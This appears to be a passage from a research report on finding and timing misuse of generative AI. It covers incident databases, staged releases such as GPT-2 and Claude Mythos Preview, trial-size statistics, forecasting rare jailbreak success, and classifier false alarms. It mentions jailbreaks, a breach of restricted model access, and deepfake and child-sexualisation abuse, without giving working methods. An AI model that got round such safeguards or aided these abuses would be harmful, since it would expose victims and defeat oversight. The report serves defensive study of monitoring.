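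The researchers followed the AI Incident Database and counted each harmful event or continuing episode, along with any later lawsuits, as one incident. A single fake nude at a school and the millions of images that Grok made around the start of 2026 could each count as one, so the total is a poor guide to the number of victims.

New datasets often draw on the same sources as older ones. *Seeking Human Security Consensus* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compiles 1,126 incidents involving generative AI from news outlets, the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository, government disclosures and published reports. If a dataset like this and an older one both suggest that a certain group came first, their agreement adds little evidence, because both may rely on the same newspaper article.

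### What the press-based study missed

Marchal and colleagues found their 191 cases of misuse in two ways. A commercial monitoring tool searched millions of sources, including X, Reddit, blogs and news sites, and the researchers searched news and blogs by hand with a list of English keywords. The reports date from January 2023 to March 2024.

In nearly nine in ten cases, people used what a tool could already do rather than attacking the tool. The most common goal, in 27% of cases, was to influence public opinion. Making money accounted for 21%, fraud for 18%, and harassment for only about 6%.

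Jailbreakers hardly appear in these results. The researchers recorded four uses of jailbreaking, all for research, while Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreaks over a largely overlapping period. The two numbers measure different things, because a jailbreak posted on a forum is not necessarily a case of misuse. But a historian who relied on the press would hardly know that people jailbreak models as a hobby. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks may occur without much publicity.

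Marchal and colleagues' study also has few school cases compared with official records. In South Korea alone, people reported 297 sexual deepfake cases to the police in the first seven months of 2024. That is about 50% more than the study's worldwide total for all kinds of misuse, though the study covered a period twice as long.

The researchers warn that journalists prefer sensational incidents, which may exaggerate some kinds of misuse. 404 Media, whose articles were among the study's sources, agreed that press reports are biased but thought they understated sexual deepfakes. Many publications avoid the subject because pornography is taboo, and one article can represent a huge number of images. A man who sold fakes through the membership site Patreon had made 53,190 fakes of celebrities before the site closed his account. The Telegram and 4chan groups behind the Taylor Swift pictures were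 active before that story broke and kept posting daily afterwards. 404 Media concluded that research based on press reports is "directionally likely to be accurate" but badly underestimates the scale.

404 Media has an interest in saying that its own subject deserves more coverage, but its argument is sound and compatible with the researchers' warning. Journalists are interested in new kinds of abuse and lose interest as similar cases accumulate. Press reports are therefore better evidence of when a practice became news than of how common it was. They can help to date the first case only if a reporter hears of it, and reporters are more likely to hear about a case on a public forum than one in a boys' group chat.

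### Children in the incident databases

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) has the largest collection of cases involving children. The researchers selected 1,331 incidents that involved AI and affected someone under 18, of which 1,143 came from the OECD, 141 from the AIAAIC Repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database. A study that used only the AI Incident Database would have found fewer than one in 28 of them.

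The team classified each incident by the type of harm and by the failure most directly involved. About a third of the cases, 447, concerned the sexualisation or sexual exploitation of children. However, the collection goes well beyond generative AI, including a weapons detector that mistook a pupil's bag of crisps for a gun and apps that recommended material about suicide to teenagers.

Two members of the team classified the incidents independently before settling their differences, and the researchers measured their agreement on a random sample of 150. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by luck:

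α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders did no better than chance. Researchers conventionally want more than 0.80 for firm conclusions and accept 0.67 to 0.80 for tentative ones. The team reached 0.73 for types of harm and 0.67 for types of failure. Agreement on whether an incident could plausibly have led to serious harm was only 0.58 on a similar measure, Cohen's kappa.

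The lower agreement on failures makes misuse harder to count, because the coders had particular trouble telling malicious use from other improper use. They put only 100 of the 447 sexual cases under malicious use and 138 under "contextual norms violation", meaning that a system broke expectations about safety or age. Some of those 138 may have involved no deliberate misuse, as when a chatbot brought up sex unprompted, while others may belong under malicious use. The share of sexual cases that somebody caused on purpose is therefore uncertain, even within this collection.

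Jiao and colleagues didn't record who first reported each incident, so their data can't show whether children, parents, journalists or regulators usually notice first. They suggest recording this in future. They also point out that every account reached them through an adult, such as a journalist, litigant or regulator, and not directly from a child. If a girl noticed fake nudes weeks before her parents called a newspaper, the data wouldn't show that she noticed first.

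The researchers found few incidents before 2020, a sharp rise after that and an even faster one after 2022. Part of the increase is surely real, because more children were using AI and better tools were available. But journalists were also looking harder for such stories, and it's impossible to tell from the data how much of the increase came from each.

### Do company filings fill the gaps?

Developers and platforms see some abuses that reporters never hear of, so their disclosures might correct the press record. In November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues examined the filings in which companies disclose risks that matter to investors to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They could match 1,901 of their 9,001 incidents to a company that had filed both before and after the incident.

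A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, classified each incident and each relevant passage in the filings by type of risk. On a sample of 100 incidents, its labels closely matched a human coder's (kappa = 0.92). The researchers then checked whether the company had mentioned that type of risk. In 950 incidents, half of the total, the company had not mentioned it either before or after the incident. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases (1.7%).

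Disclosure depended heavily on who bore the losses. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk in 67% of system failures, which can lead to lawsuits and lost sales, but in only 2% of cases of harm to society, such as disinformation. Fraud, scams and manipulation fell in between, with 42% undisclosed. In most of those cases an outsider or a user misused the system, for example to run deepfake advertisements on Facebook, and the victims rather than the company lost the money.

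The companies may still have known about the other 98% of incidents. SEC filings are meant for investors, and a huge company can reasonably decide that one scam doesn't affect its value. The matched sample also excluded OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish reports on misuse, because neither was registered with the SEC. The study does show that these filings can't replace news coverage as a record of who was harmed and when. It also suggests that developers may be the first to notice harmful uses more often than the databases indicate, since what they see in their logs seldom becomes a public incident.

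Large companies also dominate the sample, with Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounting for 76% of the matched incidents. Abuse of a small nudify app is less likely to attract attention than a mistake by Google, even if the abuse does more harm.

### Why private victims go uncounted

Researchers who collect abusive images directly depend less on the press, but visibility still affects what they find. In their study of sexual deepfakes on 4chan, Cui and colleagues give three reasons why earlier research paid little attention to private victims.

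The team identified 2,700 different celebrities, but the ten most frequent accounted for almost 16% of the celebrity material and the top 50 for 38%. Anyone who looks at such a collection soon notices the same famous faces. The private targets are far more numerous, and each appears in only a few images or videos, so no single case stands out.

Fakes of private people also spread less. The researchers found fakes of one celebrity in 38 separate threads, while fakes of a private person rarely left the thread where they first appeared. A study that samples popular public sites will therefore miss most fakes of private people, and the victims may not see them either.

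Finally, private victims attract less attention when they do find out. A famous actress can call on lawyers and reporters, whereas a student may have neither and may not want anyone to know. This third reason is plausible, but the researchers had no data on how many victims complained or to whom.

Cui and colleagues say they chose 4chan partly because its size and accessibility made it suitable for measurement. Those are good reasons, but studies that choose a forum this way add nothing to what is known about closed ones. Forums such as 4chan and Reddit would therefore dominate the research even if most of the abuse took place in private chats.

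### How a later practice can be reported first

Visibility can strongly distort the apparent order of events, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that each week boys at ten schools make fake nudes of classmates, and that each case has a 1% chance of becoming public. Suppose also that people post 100 sexual deepfakes a day in open threads on a social platform, and that each post has a 1% chance of being reported.

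If *r* is the number of cases in a given period and *p* is the chance that any one of them becomes public, the average wait for the first report is

1 / (*r* × *p*).

For the schools this is 1 / (10 × 0.01) = 10 weeks. For the platform it is 1 / (100 × 0.01) = 1 day. A case is equally likely to become public in either place, but the platform produces 70 times as many cases a week. The first school case would become public as quickly only if each case had a 70% chance of doing so.

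Suppose that the abuse in schools began first. The probability that it is still unreported after *t* weeks is 0.99^(10*t*). Once the abuse on the platform begins, it almost always produces the next report. The table shows the probability that the public learns of the abuse on the platform before the abuse in schools.

| Head start of the schools | Chance that the platform is reported first |
|---|---|
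| None | 99% |
| 4 weeks | 66% |
| 10 weeks | 36% |
| 26 weeks | 7% |

A lead of half a year is usually enough to give the schools an even chance of being reported first, but a lead of a month is not. So the order of first reports is weak evidence of which came first when two practices appear within weeks of each other, and much better evidence when they appear years apart.

Contrary to the calculation's assumption, real cases don't come to light independently. After one school makes the news, parents elsewhere recognise what has happened to their daughters and reporters start calling other schools. The first report may take months to appear, and the next ten may follow within a fortnight. A sudden cluster of cases, like those at schools in autumn 2023, can therefore reflect a change in attention as well as in behaviour.

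### The bias towards English

All three incident studies rely mainly on English-language sources or share databases that do. Marchal and colleagues' keywords included ten AI model names, such as GPT, Claude and Midjourney, but none from China or South Korea. Jiao and colleagues didn't record the country of each incident, so they can't tell how uneven their coverage is. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the databases over-represent large companies from English-speaking countries.

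This makes British and American cases look earlier than they may have been. Westfield High School became an international story in autumn 2023, but in 2021 teenagers already made up almost two thirds of the suspects in South Korean cases of fake sexual videos. Not all of them had targeted classmates, but teenagers were committing this kind of abuse well before most English-speaking readers heard about it.

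Searching in more languages would correct only part of the bias. Some of the early Korean victims went to the police rather than to newspapers, so there may have been no article to translate. Kenyan users of X warned about Grok in English, on a Kenyan news site. A database could miss a warning like that because it doesn't cover the right outlets.

### Which claims hold up?

The best check on whether a group really came first is a record that doesn't depend on publicity, such as police statistics, a developer's logs or a survey of victims. Where no such record exists, the tool's release date at least limits how much earlier anyone else could have found the same use.

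Release dates support part of the claim about trolls. Reporters noticed 4chan users abusing ElevenLabs' voice cloning within a week of its launch, and Bing Image Creator within three days. Anyone who abused the public versions before them had a lead of less than a week. So trolls were among the first to misuse these products, even if their love of attention also made them easier to notice.

These groups were not necessarily the first. A fraudster could have cloned somebody's voice on the day ElevenLabs opened without the victim ever learning how it was done. Testers may also have misused a product before its public release. Microsoft Designer had been open for about nine months before the Swift images became news, so others could have misused it earlier. No trolling board is known to have started the abuse of Grok. At most, the evidence supports the claim that trolls often try new products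 within days and that outsiders notice them sooner than other abusers.

Hobbyists have a stronger claim to being first, at least for techniques. The face-swapping videos of 2017, the FakeApp program and the add-ons for depicting real people all left dated posts or files. Somebody may have built similar software earlier and kept it private, but there is no sign of it, and the later versions were clearly based on the public ones. The claim is weaker for jailbreaks, because public posts show only when a method reached a forum, and a developer's own testers or a closed group may have known of it for months.

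The first people to use a technique are also not necessarily the first to use it harmfully. DeepNude was a commercial product, and ordinary users of X needed no help from hobbyists to abuse Grok. Hobbyists probably led while the tools were difficult to use, but we have little reason to expect them to lead when a tool does the whole job on request.

Claims about teenagers need the most correction, in two directions. Most abuse at schools happens in private chats, so it is probably far more common than the databases suggest, and it probably began earlier. But the cases that do come out are unusually newsworthy, so news coverage, like the Korean police figures, may overstate teenagers' share of all offenders.

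Unreported cases make it harder to say when pupils first used finished nudify tools, though allowing for those cases doesn't suggest that pupils invented AI-made fake nudes. If one school a week had a case, and each case had a 1 in 200 chance of becoming public, the first report would take an average of 200 weeks. That is nearly four years, most of the time between the launch of DeepNude in June 2019 and the events in Almendralejo. Some pupils may therefore have been among the earliest users of nudify tools, even though the best-known school cases date from 2023.

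## How much can a staged release reveal?

Developers have staged releases by model size, by invitation, by feature and by profession. The table lists five well-known cases.

| Case | What people could use at first | What the developer held back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | The smallest of four versions | The larger versions, for three to nine months |
| DALL-E 2 (OpenAI, 2022) | The image generator, for invited users | Access for everyone else, and the sharing of realistic faces |
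| LLaMA (Meta, 2023) | The model's weights, for approved researchers | Access for everyone else |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI, from 2023) | Ready-made voices | Copying a person's voice from a recording |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | The model, for about 50 organisations that maintain important software | Access for everyone else |

### GPT-2: release by size

GPT-2 was a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. The company feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It published the next two versions in May and August, and the largest, with about 1.5 billion weights, in November.

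*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that during those nine months OpenAI watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but nobody doing it. The discussions had declined by mid-May, and the participants seemed to know little about machine learning. The researchers thought press coverage of the launch had prompted most of the discussion. They warned that skilled groups would be much harder to observe, and knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

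Outside partners learned more about what people could do with GPT-2. An extremism research team at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned it on four collections of extremist writing and found that it learned to reproduce each ideology fairly quickly. At Cornell University, Kreps and McCain showed people hand-picked fake news stories written by GPT-2. Readers found stories from the second-smallest version credible about 66% of the time. Stories from the two largest versions scored around 75%, about the same as real New York Times articles. A follow-up study found that the last increase in size improved credibility less than the one before. The main advantage of releasing by size is that a developer can measure what each increase adds before releasing the next version.

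The delay could not have lasted much longer. Students at two universities had already replicated GPT-2, and one group had published its version.

A different harm appeared only after the full release, when players of AI Dungeon, which first ran on GPT-2, came across sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI had not included sexual role-play in its examples of likely misuse, and it had chosen which forums to watch with disinformation and hate in mind. Solaiman and colleagues foresaw that an easy interface could let unskilled people misuse language models, as an app had done for deepfakes, but they could not predict when that would happen.

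### The misuse OpenAI expected and the misuse it met

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 as a hosted model, at first to a small group. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes the next two years. The company had designed its rules and detection around the misuse it expected, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a model that writes code. It then stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses, and had anticipated others without expecting them to be so common.

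Wrong expectations also led to a poor safeguard. Earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on people writing long misleading articles, so OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts, which draw attention to misleading content, could be the greater risk.

OpenAI also admits that it was slower to deal with misuse when it had no clear policy covering it. It doesn't mention AI Dungeon, but its late response to the abuse there is consistent with this.

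The company gave no figures for each kind of misuse, so we cannot tell how far its expectations were wrong. It monitored most closely for the misuse it expected, so the unexpected kinds it found were probably the frequent or blatant ones.

### DALL-E 2: release by invitation

OpenAI gave its image generator DALL-E 2 to a limited number of trusted users in April 2022. Jang (2022) reports in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that they had made over three million images by 18 May. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly. Reviewers confirmed that about 30% of the flagged images broke the rules, and OpenAI closed the accounts responsible. Fewer than one in 6,600 of the downloaded or shared images were therefore confirmed violations.

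The preview helped OpenAI improve its filters. Early users also flagged biased images, which OpenAI used to develop and test a fix. But OpenAI had asked these users not to share realistic pictures that included faces, so the low violation rate is weak evidence of how people would use the tool to deceive others or humiliate a particular person. OpenAI began to allow such pictures in June, when it said it could block attempts to depict public figures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces*.

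A small group of trusted users who could lose their accounts was also unlikely to organise anything like the racist propaganda that 4chan users made with the next model, DALL-E 3, when it opened to the public. But Sora 2 also opened by invitation, and users still abused it within days.

### LLaMA: a trial that leaked

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers it approved case by case. It let them download the weights, so it could not withdraw access. Within days somebody had leaked the models, and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that a download link appeared on 4chan and spread quickly. Meta said that some people had tried to "circumvent the approval process" but defended its approach. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought the model was "in the worst place of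 all", still fairly closed to the public but available to anyone malicious who looked for it.

The limited stage was too short to reveal anything about misuse, but it showed that Meta could not keep the weights within the approved group. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta in June to ask how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to prevent a leak. They could cite only minor misuse of LLaMA, such as generating profiles and automating chats on the dating app Tinder, but they expected spammers and criminals to follow.

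Hobbyists soon found a more troubling use. In *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*, Weiss and Sternlicht (2024) report how 18 developers and founders described the growth of chatbots without safeguards. One said the leak had been "pivotal in getting it in the hands of tinkerers". The founders of eight services said they used or had used Meta's models. One of these services offered more than 500 role-play scenarios that sexualised children, and its founder claimed more than $1 million in annualised revenue.

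The leak was only partly responsible. That service's paid chatbots ran on Llama 2, which Meta deliberately released to developers in the summer of 2023. Even a secure trial would probably not have revealed this use, because approved researchers were unlikely to start a sexual role-play business.

### Voice Engine: release by feature

Voice Engine, which OpenAI developed in late 2022, can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes how the company released the safer features first. In September 2023, OpenAI used the model to give ChatGPT a few voices based on professional actors, and in November it gave developers six preset voices. It let only a small group of partners clone other voices.

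That group had about 10 developers when OpenAI announced the preview in March 2024, according to The Japan Times (2024). The company had planned to admit as many as 100. After hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and artists, it chose a smaller trial, which was safer but could reveal less about harmful uses.

OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) lists the partners' projects, such as reading aloud to children, translating videos and restoring the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour. It mentions no abuse, which the terms of the trial made unlikely. Partners needed the speaker's explicit consent, had to tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and could not let individual users create their own voices. The trial therefore excluded almost everyone who might want to clone the voice of a former colleague or a politician.

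When OpenAI announced its preview, people were already abusing other companies' voice cloning tools. 4chan users had done so with ElevenLabs' tool, and Fortune (2024) reported that New Hampshire authorities were investigating calls to thousands of voters that imitated President Biden's voice. OpenAI could learn more about misuse from these cases than from its own partners.

OpenAI has kept the restriction in some form ever since. Salama (2025) announced broader access that December in *Updates for developers building with voice*, but only for "eligible customers". According to its developer guide, OpenAI now lets any paying developer design a new voice from a written description, but still limits cloning to eligible customers, who must upload a recording of the speaker's consent.

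### Claude Mythos Preview: release by profession

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that it was a general-purpose model, but that Anthropic considered it so good at finding software flaws that the industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing.

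This limited stage was mainly meant to repair likely targets before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, says that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious in those projects and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious.

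The programme also showed that people could not fix flaws as fast as the model found them. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic expects people to trust claims they can't check. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic points out that its reports were recent, that the industry normally allows 90 days for repairs, and that publishing details too early would help attackers. Those are good reasons to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, but withholding them leaves outsiders unable to judge the programme for months.

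Unauthorized users had access to Anthropic's Mythos model for 14 days before the public learned of the breach. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a few members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. Fortune (2026) adds that they shared a Discord chat and got in partly because one of them worked for a contractor.

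Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join the project, and said that Anthropic had yet to develop safeguards strong enough for a general release. Within ten days, however, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse. Glasswing was unlikely to reveal the narrow jailbreak that soon led to Fable's suspension, because the project's partners were using the model to defend their own software and had no need to defeat Fable's safeguards.

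Anthropic now sells one underlying model in two forms. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 has safeguards and is available to everyone, while vetted security specialists and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2.

### How large does a trial have to be?

Suppose that a share *p* of users would try a particular abuse during the trial and be recorded doing so. If users act independently, the chance that none of *n* users leaves such a record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the trial shows at least one case is therefore

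1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table shows the result if one in 10,000 ordinary users would try a given abuse and be recorded trying it, and vetted users are a hundred times less likely to do so.

| Users in the trial | Chance of a case among ordinary users | Chance of a case among vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 3% |

An abuse that only one user in 10,000 tries still matters in a large release, because a million ordinary users would include about 100 who try it. A trial of 1,000 would probably include none of them. In May 2022 OpenAI was adding up to 1,000 people a week to the DALL-E 2 preview, and at that rate adding 30,000 would take about seven months.

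Vetting users makes a trial both safer and less informative, because it removes the people whose behaviour the developer most needs to see. Even a trial with 30,000 vetted users would therefore reveal less about harmful uses than one with 1,000 ordinary users.

A developer that notices more of the abuse can run a smaller trial. The share *p* is the chance that a user tries the abuse multiplied by the chance that the developer notices. If one user in 1,000 tries it and the developer notices a tenth of those users, *p* is one in 10,000, and the trial needs about 30,000 people for a 95% chance of noticing at least one case. If the developer notices all of them, 3,000 people are enough. OpenAI's early systems checked mainly for propaganda and malware, so they were less likely to detect other abuses.

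### What a trial without any cases proves

If no case appears among *n* users, statisticians often use the *rule of three*, which says with 95% confidence that the true share is at most about 3/*n*. It follows from the same formula. The largest plausible *p* is the one that would still produce no cases 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

A clean trial with 1,000 users is therefore consistent with a share of up to 0.3%, or as many as 3,000 cases among a million users. The approximation is poor for very small trials, but the exact formula still gives an upper limit of 26% for a trial with 10 participants, such as the Voice Engine preview.

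The rule is valid only if the people in the trial resemble later users. A trial that finds no misuse among hospital staff and translators gives no upper limit on misuse by 4chan users. The rule also requires the developer to record every attempt at misuse. If the developer notices only a tenth of them, the limit on actual attempts is ten times as high.

The assumption that users act independently is also doubtful, because people copy one another. A trial may turn up no cases until one member has an idea, and then dozens in a day. No calculation based on the weeks before would have predicted the surge in Grok's images after Musk shared his bikini picture.

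The share can also change when the product changes. xAI could have tested Grok's "Edit Image" button with a small group first, but public abuse since May had already shown the danger.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

A small test can reveal more if the developer measures how close each request came to succeeding. A language model's answers to the same request vary, so a harmful request that it almost always refuses might succeed once in 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the request's *elicitation probability*. A test that makes each request once and records only whether the answer was harmful would miss this small chance.

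If *q* is the elicitation probability of a request, the researchers convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln *q*),

which rises as the request becomes more effective. They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect such a line. They then extend the line to estimate how effective the best request would be in a much larger set.

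On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests reduces −ln *q* by the same proportion, which is a third in the invented example below.

| Number of requests | Typical success rate of the most effective request | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A test that asked each of the 1,000 questions once would probably have produced nothing harmful. But the trend indicates that a larger set of requests will probably contain one that produces harmful output fairly often.

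Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the results from the full sets. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, since a true rate of 1% could be forecast as anything from 0.1% to 10%. But across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they encourage a developer to release too early.

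Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. They forecast when at least one request would succeed more than half the time, and 75% of these forecasts were right.

The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. Real attackers change their wording when a model refuses, and the researchers did not test that. Their tests also went no further than a thousand times the original sample size, whereas a popular model receives billions of requests.

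A developer also has to name the harmful behaviour before forecasting it. The method could have helped OpenAI estimate how often GPT-3 would write propaganda, but it would not have helped anyone think of medical spam. It is also of little use when a tool does not refuse. Grok often obeyed plain requests to undress women, so xAI needed to know how many people would make them.

### Whom to invite

People who suffer or study an abuse can often describe it without trying it. An organisation that works with teenagers could tell the makers of an image tool what a boy might do with his classmates' Instagram photos. Past victims know which complaints platforms ignore. Testing X's complaint process with people like them might have exposed its weaknesses before Grok began to edit pictures. Moderators know how users reword a request after a refusal and how many reports a small team can handle.

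Hobbyists can make a trial more revealing because they are more likely than ordinary users to try something unexpected. If one hobbyist in 100 would try an abuse that only one ordinary user in 10,000 would, a trial with 300 hobbyists has the same 95% chance of revealing it as a trial with 30,000 ordinary users. This applies von Hippel's argument for studying lead users to misuse. However, the one-in-100 figure is invented, and hobbyists who know the developer is watching may behave better than they would at home.

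Invited experts can show that an abuse is possible, but not how common it will be. A developer therefore needs both a varied group of testers and a later stage with ordinary users. Those users should be able to use the risky features. The DALL-E 2 preview partly prevented this by discouraging people from sharing images of faces.

Developers accept in principle that they should consult widely. A statement of best practices that OpenAI published advises them to "solicit broad input", and the company talked to activists against online abuse while it was releasing GPT-2. But it names no victims' group among its partners for GPT-2 or Voice Engine. The partners it names for GPT-2 were universities and research institutes, and those it names for Voice Engine were companies, a non-profit health system and other organisations with beneficial projects.

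A developer that chooses its own testers may also prefer friendly ones. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. The board would still need a rule for choosing among people who all claim to represent victims or users, and the developer would have to trust the board's choices.

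### Objections to staged release

Testing for some kinds of abuse can itself cause harm. Using a stranger's photo to test whether a tool makes sexual deepfakes would create another victim, and few people can lawfully handle sexual images of children. Victims may also find the work distressing. Advocates and victims can avoid much of this by writing scenarios for the developer's own specialists, who can test them on pictures of consenting adults. Developers should pay the advocates and victims, since their knowledge comes from painful experience.

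Each additional tester increases the risk of a leak. One person with the LLaMA files was enough to make that whole trial pointless. The Mythos breach was easier to contain because Anthropic hosted the model and could close the accounts. This is a strong reason to run trials on hosted models, even when the developer plans to publish the weights later, and to give hobbyists only hosted access.

Delay also has drawbacks. People who had lost their voices could have benefited from Voice Engine sooner, and researchers waited nine months for the full GPT-2. OpenAI now considers its caution over GPT-2 excessive, given what the model could do. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, which it calls iterative deployment. The surprises it met with GPT-3 support that view, but people outside the company bear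 much of the harm from learning this way, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in releasing products early.

Limited access also gives power to those who have it. Glasswing's first partners could repair their own software months before smaller organisations had a comparable model. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) points out that the unauthorised users had access before the US government's cybersecurity agency did. Anthropic's second group of partners partly answers this objection, since it came from more than 15 countries and included water, power and healthcare organisations. But governments can narrow access again. After the US government restricted exports of Mythos 5, Anthropic first restored access to a set of American organisations, with the government's approval.

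The hardest objection to answer is that competitors may release a similar tool anyway. While OpenAI was limiting DALL-E 2 in 2022, Stability AI published an open-weight image generator, Stable Diffusion, which people used to make sexual deepfakes. ElevenLabs had opened its voice cloning to the public more than a year before OpenAI announced its preview. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

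A developer that limits a release can give other people time to prepare, but it can't prevent an abuse that a competitor's product allows. OpenAI used its voice preview to urge banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, a precaution that works whichever company's tool a fraudster uses. The benefit of such a delay depends on how quickly others act. About six weeks into Glasswing, maintainers had fixed only one in seven of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

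## How could developers watch the places where misuse appears?

A trial reveals only what its participants try, so developers also have to watch how people use a tool after its release. They can learn of misuse through six main channels.

| Channel | What it shows | Who can see it | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of a hosted model | Requests, answers and patterns across accounts | The developer | Within seconds, if a detector recognises the misuse | Open-weight models, other firms' tools, and what users do with the results |
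| Complaints from users and victims | Harm to a particular person | The platform or developer that receives the complaint | Hours to years, depending on when the victim finds out | Victims who don't know, are ashamed or give up |
| Public posts | Requests and results that people share openly | Anyone | Hours or days | Anything people share privately |
| Forums | New techniques, and demand for them | Anyone on open forums, only members on closed ones | Days to months | Groups that vet their members, and people who act alone |
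| Schools and child-protection hotlines | Abuse of children, including images that few others may lawfully examine | Staff and analysts, who can pass on summaries | Usually weeks or months | Cases that nobody reports, and most adult victims |
| Journalists and outside researchers | Patterns across several companies | Everyone, after publication | Days for public abuse, often months for private abuse | Routine cases, and countries they don't cover |

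The biggest gaps in monitoring are private group chats and open-weight models run on private computers. Outsiders usually learn of misuse there only when somebody leaks the results or complains.

### Classifiers and false alarms

A popular hosted model receives too many requests for people to read, so developers use *classifiers*, programs that score each request or answer for how likely it is to be harmful. The developer sets a threshold, and any score above it raises an alarm, which may block the request or send it to a human reviewer.

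Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, 1 in 100,000 of them harmful, and the classifier flags 95% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones.

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | About 10,000 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is true. In general, let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, known as the *base rate*. If the classifier flags a share *d* of the harmful requests and a share *f* of the harmless ones, the share of alarms that are true is

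*hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

If a reviewer needs two minutes for each alarm, reviewing this batch takes about 336 hours, or a full working day for 42 people. A classifier that caught every harmful request would add only five true alarms and wouldn't reduce the workload. To make half the alarms true, the developer would have to cut false alarms to about one in every 105,000 harmless requests.

A second, slower classifier can re-examine the alarms. If it kept 95% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones, reviewers would receive about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones. The gain would be smaller if both classifiers tended to make the same mistakes.

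Counting alarms by account also helps, because many people who misuse a tool do so repeatedly. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 500,000 accounts with 20 requests each, and five accounts make all the harmful ones. If reviewers looked only at accounts with at least two alarms, they would almost certainly see all five, along with about 94 innocent accounts. But they would miss anyone who made a single harmful request. The calculation also assumes false alarms occur at random.

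### Detectors that have to keep learning

A classifier also goes out of date. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) combined 3,900 jailbreak attempts with 19,650 harmless requests, all dated February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

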